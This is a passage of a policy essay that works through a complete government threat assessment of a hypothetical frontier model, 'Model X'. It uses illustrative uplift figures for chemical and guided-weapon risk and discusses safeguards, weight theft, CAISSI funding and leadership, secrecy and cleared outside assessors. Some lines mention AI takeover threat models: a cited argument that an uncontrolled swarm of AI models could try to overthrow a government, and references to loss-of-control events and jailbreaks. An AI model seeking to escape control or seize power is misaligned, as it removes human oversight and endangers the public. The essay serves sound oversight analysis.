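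Model X adds 1.5 percentage points compared with no AI, but half of that gain was already available. Suppose the armed group's chance of building a working guided rocket within two years is 10% without AI, 12% with the open-weight model and 25% with Model X. Model X then adds 15 percentage points compared with no AI, and 13 of them are new. A chemist would still find the table above more alarming.

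With Model X, production is no longer the weakest step in the chemical pathway. Even if the next model guaranteed success at both chemistry steps, the group's overall chance of success could not exceed 7.5% unless the group also got better at obtaining ingredients or releasing the product.

### Safeguards, defences and interactions

The sixth part covers safeguards, theft and open release. If Model X's safeguards stop four in five groups, those groups can still use the open-weight model. The average chance of success is then 1.5%, which is 0.15 percentage points higher than with the open-weight model alone. Publishing Model X's weights would make that increase five times as large, at 0.75 points.

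The risk from theft falls between these two figures. If stolen weights had a 10% chance of reaching such groups, the expected addition would rise from 0.15 points to 0.21. That chance is probably too high for theft by a state, which would have good reasons to keep the weights to itself, but a criminal might sell them to anyone.

The seventh part is defences, which can matter more than the model. If stricter customer checks by suppliers halved the group's chance of obtaining ingredients, its overall chance with an unprotected Model X would be 1.05%, lower than before Model X existed. Assessors who studied only the model would miss this option. Customer checks would not help against guided rockets, however, so defenders would have to rely on jamming and component controls.

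In the eighth part, assessors look for interactions between the model's capabilities. The chemists might correctly test Model X on chemistry and the engineers might correctly test it on drones, while nobody checks whether its engineering helps with the last step of the chemical pathway. If that help raised the chance of an effective release from 25% to 35%, the overall figure would rise from 2.1% to 2.94%, and the gain over the open-weight model would more than double.

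### Confidence, and when to start again

The ninth part states how confident the assessors are and what evidence contradicts their conclusions. Confidence is separate from probability. Assessors might put the chemical group's chance at 2.1% but consider anything from 1% to 4% plausible, because nobody has run a laboratory trial. That range includes the 1.35% for the open-weight model, so Model X might add nothing. They could be more confident about guidance software if they had flown real drones with it.

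Contrary evidence should appear beside the finding it weakens. For example, the chemists might report that Model X gave wrong advice on a third of production problems, and that they noticed the errors only because they were experts.

A complete threat assessment should also include dissenting judgements. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that an uncontrolled swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as next year. Many officials would reject that claim, but he was head of safety at CAISSI until this year and still advises it, so an assessment of loss of control should record his view and the evidence that would count for or against it.

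The tenth part lists the events that would trigger a new assessment. For Model X, they would include a major round of retraining, a connection to laboratory robots, a theft, a plan to publish the weights, and a documented case of misuse. Changes outside the company also count, such as an open-weight model catching up with Model X, because safeguards on Model X would then lose most of their value.

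Events other than a release can trigger an assessment. On 2 December, three US cyber agencies said that American developers had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies examined the discoveries with the companies and concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. An assessment that covered only the weeks before a release could have missed the discoveries.

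Some changes, such as users becoming more skilled with AI, are too gradual to count as events. Reviewing the assessment on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, would account for them.

### Three verdicts on one model

The table compares the complete assessment of Model X with two narrower ones.

| Assessment | What it finds | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber test only | Below the threshold | Model X is not a covered frontier model, so the order provides no early access and the company releases it |
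| CBRN test | Strong chemistry, moderate biology, nuclear ability unknown | Officials ask for chemistry safeguards, and perhaps a delay |
| Full assessment | Little added chemical risk behind safeguards, much more if the weights escape, and a large gain for armed groups building guided weapons | The company releases a closed model, checks customers who want guidance software, protects the weights closely and doesn't publish them |

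The cyber test is accurate for cyber risk, but a model classed as "not a covered frontier model" could still be dangerous in other ways.

The CBRN test does better, provided the testers examine chemistry separately instead of inferring it from biology. But it doesn't cover guided weapons, where Model X adds most. It could also be too strict about chemistry, because it measures the 0.75 points the model adds without safeguards, while the protected product would add only 0.15. A full assessment can therefore justify a quicker release in one domain and more caution in another.

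Congress is considering a bill close to what the second row describes. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

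If Model X were covered, the review should detect its chemistry capabilities, but guidance software seems to fall outside the list. Developers could also go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects them from endless delay, but an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through.

### Who knows what

No single institution can do all ten parts.

| Institution | What it can supply | Main limitation |
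|---|---|---|
| Developers | The model without safeguards, records of use, release plans | They profit from a release |
| Intelligence agencies | Who wants to cause harm, and who might steal a model | They can seldom show outsiders their evidence |
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | The secret knowledge needed to judge nuclear answers | Few outsiders have clearance to check their work |
| CAISSI and UK AISI | Skill in designing and running tests | They can't compel a developer to act |
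| Health agencies, police, suppliers and infrastructure operators | The state of the defences | Each knows only its own part |

The assessment will go badly if each contributor writes its own chapter without consulting the others. Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a group has rocket motors and a workshop but has failed to recruit programmers. The evaluators should then start by testing whether an AI model can write guidance software. If it can, the group may no longer need programmers and may start buying sensors, so the agency should watch for those purchases.

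Part of the government structure for this already exists. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests and that they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. Staffing is harder, because a process chemist who needs a security clearance won't get one within a 30-day review. Rosen and O'Brien recommend a reserve of experts who already have clearances for emergencies. The same reserve could also help with routine tests.

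Someone also has to combine the parts of the assessment. CAISI is the natural choice. Its 2025 mandate already includes working with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI should not also decide whether a model may be released, because an assessor who has to defend a decision will be tempted to adjust the evidence for it.

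### CAISSI's money, leaders and silence

CAISI is experienced, having completed more than 40 evaluations by May. Its agreements with developers allow tests before and after release, and in classified environments. But NIST's announcement doesn't break these evaluations down by domain, so it's unclear how many would have tested Model X's chemistry skills, let alone its engineering skills.

If five companies each released four important models a year, the centre's $10 million allocation would come to $500,000 per model for staff, computing and outside experts, with nothing left for research. That might pay for short tests and one or two careful examinations, but it would hardly cover a trial with people in a laboratory.

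The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The acting director, Arvind Raman, also runs the Commerce Department office that oversees the centre, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*.

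Transformer reports that in June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Some of the centre's work is still made public, since Scale was able to publish DualChem in October. But DualChem is a benchmark, so it shows how someone might test a model without giving the results that an assessment would include.

Even good tests help only if someone acts on the results. CAISSI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June ban, but Transformer concludes the results had little influence and the decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the president. If that is right, a complete assessment would have made no difference either. For an assessment to matter, officials would need to commit beforehand to reading it and responding in writing.

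Congress could strengthen the centre's position. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law. Transformer reports that the bill would raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed, and that a broader draft would authorise $100 million. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to another department, because Commerce's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. Moving it to the Department of Energy would bring it closer to the nuclear laboratories. But a move would help less than money and a legal mandate, since the White House could also override the centre in its new department.

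### How much Britain spends

Published comparisons of CAISSI's funding with UK AISI's seem to conflict. The Associated Press says that CAISSI's $10 million is about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies a UK budget of about $80 million. Transformer says that UK AISI has almost six times CAISSI's funding, which implies just under $60 million.

The two articles differ mainly over whether to count a loan as part of the American budget. Transformer puts CAISSI's funding this year at about $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Almost six times $15 million is a little under $90 million, so both articles fit a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. This estimate relies on rounded ratios, so an official British figure would be better evidence.

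UK AISI also has more than three times CAISSI's staff, according to Transformer, and close links to the intelligence services. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of recent models list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none from CAISSI. This is only weak evidence that CAISSI is less skilled, because companies choose what to publish and CAISSI may have reported its findings in private.

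The United States still needs its own centre despite Britain's larger budget, because UK AISI can't direct US intelligence agencies or American nuclear laboratories. But it can provide a second opinion. If the two institutes tested Model X separately before seeing each other's results, a disagreement would be an early sign that one of them had made a mistake.

### Why results may need to stay secret

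There are good reasons to classify parts of an assessment. Published test questions lose their value once developers train models on them. A detailed account of where Model X helped most would show thieves which model to steal and weapons makers what to ask it. Publishing intelligence about a group's intentions could expose the source. US law may also treat correct answers about nuclear weapons as secret.

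Critics reply that nobody can then check the work. Some told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry, particularly now that its staff informally report to a White House office. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that three senior officials were due to move to the White House altogether. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objects that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

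Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. They may be right, since its distance from the White House did little to help it in June. However, an assessor can lose independence as it gains influence.

Each side is right about different parts of the assessment. The questions, the model's answers and the intelligence usually need protection, but the list of domains, the exclusions, the version tested, the dates, the general method and the level of confidence can usually be published. For Model X, the government could publish "chemical: strong, conventional: strong, nuclear: not yet assessed" without giving much help to anyone who wants to misuse the model, because the company will advertise its chemistry and engineering abilities to customers anyway.

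The December statement on cryptography is a harder case because naming the affected systems before anyone has upgraded them could help attackers. But the statement leaves out the names, so an outside cryptographer can't tell whether the agencies are right to see no immediate and widespread threat. If the agencies set a date for publishing the details, once the upgrades are far enough along, outsiders could at least check later.

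People with clearances can check secret work sooner. Suppose an agency completes 40 evaluations a year and four contain a serious error. If a second team repeated eight, chosen at random, it would have a 61% chance of picking at least one of the faulty ones. That isn't a strong guarantee, but evaluators who expect a recheck will probably be more careful with all 40.

Congress can also review classified work. *Classified briefing set to include embattled Commerce official is postponed* (Brugger) reported in November that Senator Ted Cruz had put off a private briefing on recent AI breaches, which would have covered Mythos and what the government knew about undisclosed loss-of-control events. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats take over both chambers in January and have promised many investigations of AI companies. Briefings are a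 weak check on technical work, though, because a senator can ask why a test left out chemistry but is unlikely to notice badly scored answers.

### Outside assessors with clearances

Federally funded research and development centres could do that kind of technical checking. These are non-government organisations that work for a sponsoring agency under long-term contracts, often on secret projects. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to designate some of them as third-party assessors under the executive order. It names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a national security centre run by the non-profit MITRE.

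The proposal answers the complaint that the NSA would both set the standard and judge models against it. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as in the government's scheme for approving cloud services, where independent assessors check a product before an agency authorises it. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

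These centres depend on government money. A centre that relies on Defense Department contracts is better placed to tell a developer that its model is dangerous than to tell the department that its benchmark is poor. It would help to publish the centre's disagreements with the agency that funds it, without revealing secrets, and to have one centre write a test and another score it.

The four candidates were also chosen for their work on AI and cybersecurity. They would suit the current order, but assessing Model X requires chemists and weapons engineers. The nuclear weapons laboratories, which are under the Energy Department, belong to the same legal category of research centre, so the government could use them too without creating a new kind of institution. The extra assessment would take time, and the review lasts only 30 days, so the assessors would have to work alongside the agencies instead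 of after them.

More organizations can do the unclassified work. The White House Accord already commits six companies to external audits, but a company that chooses its own auditor can also limit the auditor's access or hire a different one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body, funded by industry fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Companies would join voluntarily, so the ones with the most to hide could stay out. Still, assigning auditors would remove their strongest motive for leniency, which is the hope of being hired again.

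Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing has left if the companies all have their own evaluators. Gottheimer offers part of an answer, arguing that outside testers lack the clearances and the capacity to replace government reviews. Auditors could check Model X's safeguards and the security of its weights, while the government assesses whatever depends on intelligence or nuclear secrets.

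### What the task force has started

The Super Intelligence Force is the closest thing the United States has to a body that could combine these parts. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is also the Director of National Intelligence, so the task force should have good access to evidence about intent. Stan reports that a vice chair, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, is building a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches and jailbreaks. Those warnings could cover many of the events that trigger a new assessment. The task force's leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but have made no new rules to enforce this.

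Another vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify the results. That is close to the division of labour described here, but CAISSI would need far more than $10 million to verify them.

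The task force's 120 days run out around 12 February 2027. It is chartered to review AI risks, how companies report incidents, and how the government could respond under its existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

The risk report it commissioned from the president's science advisers has three headings, one of which is "biosecurity and dual-use applications". "Dual-use applications" could include Model X's chemistry and its guidance software, or it could mean biology alone. None of the three headings covers nuclear weapons, escalation or influence operations. The advisers can't examine all of these domains properly in four months, but they have time to list the ones they left out, give a reason for each, and name the agency that should take it on.
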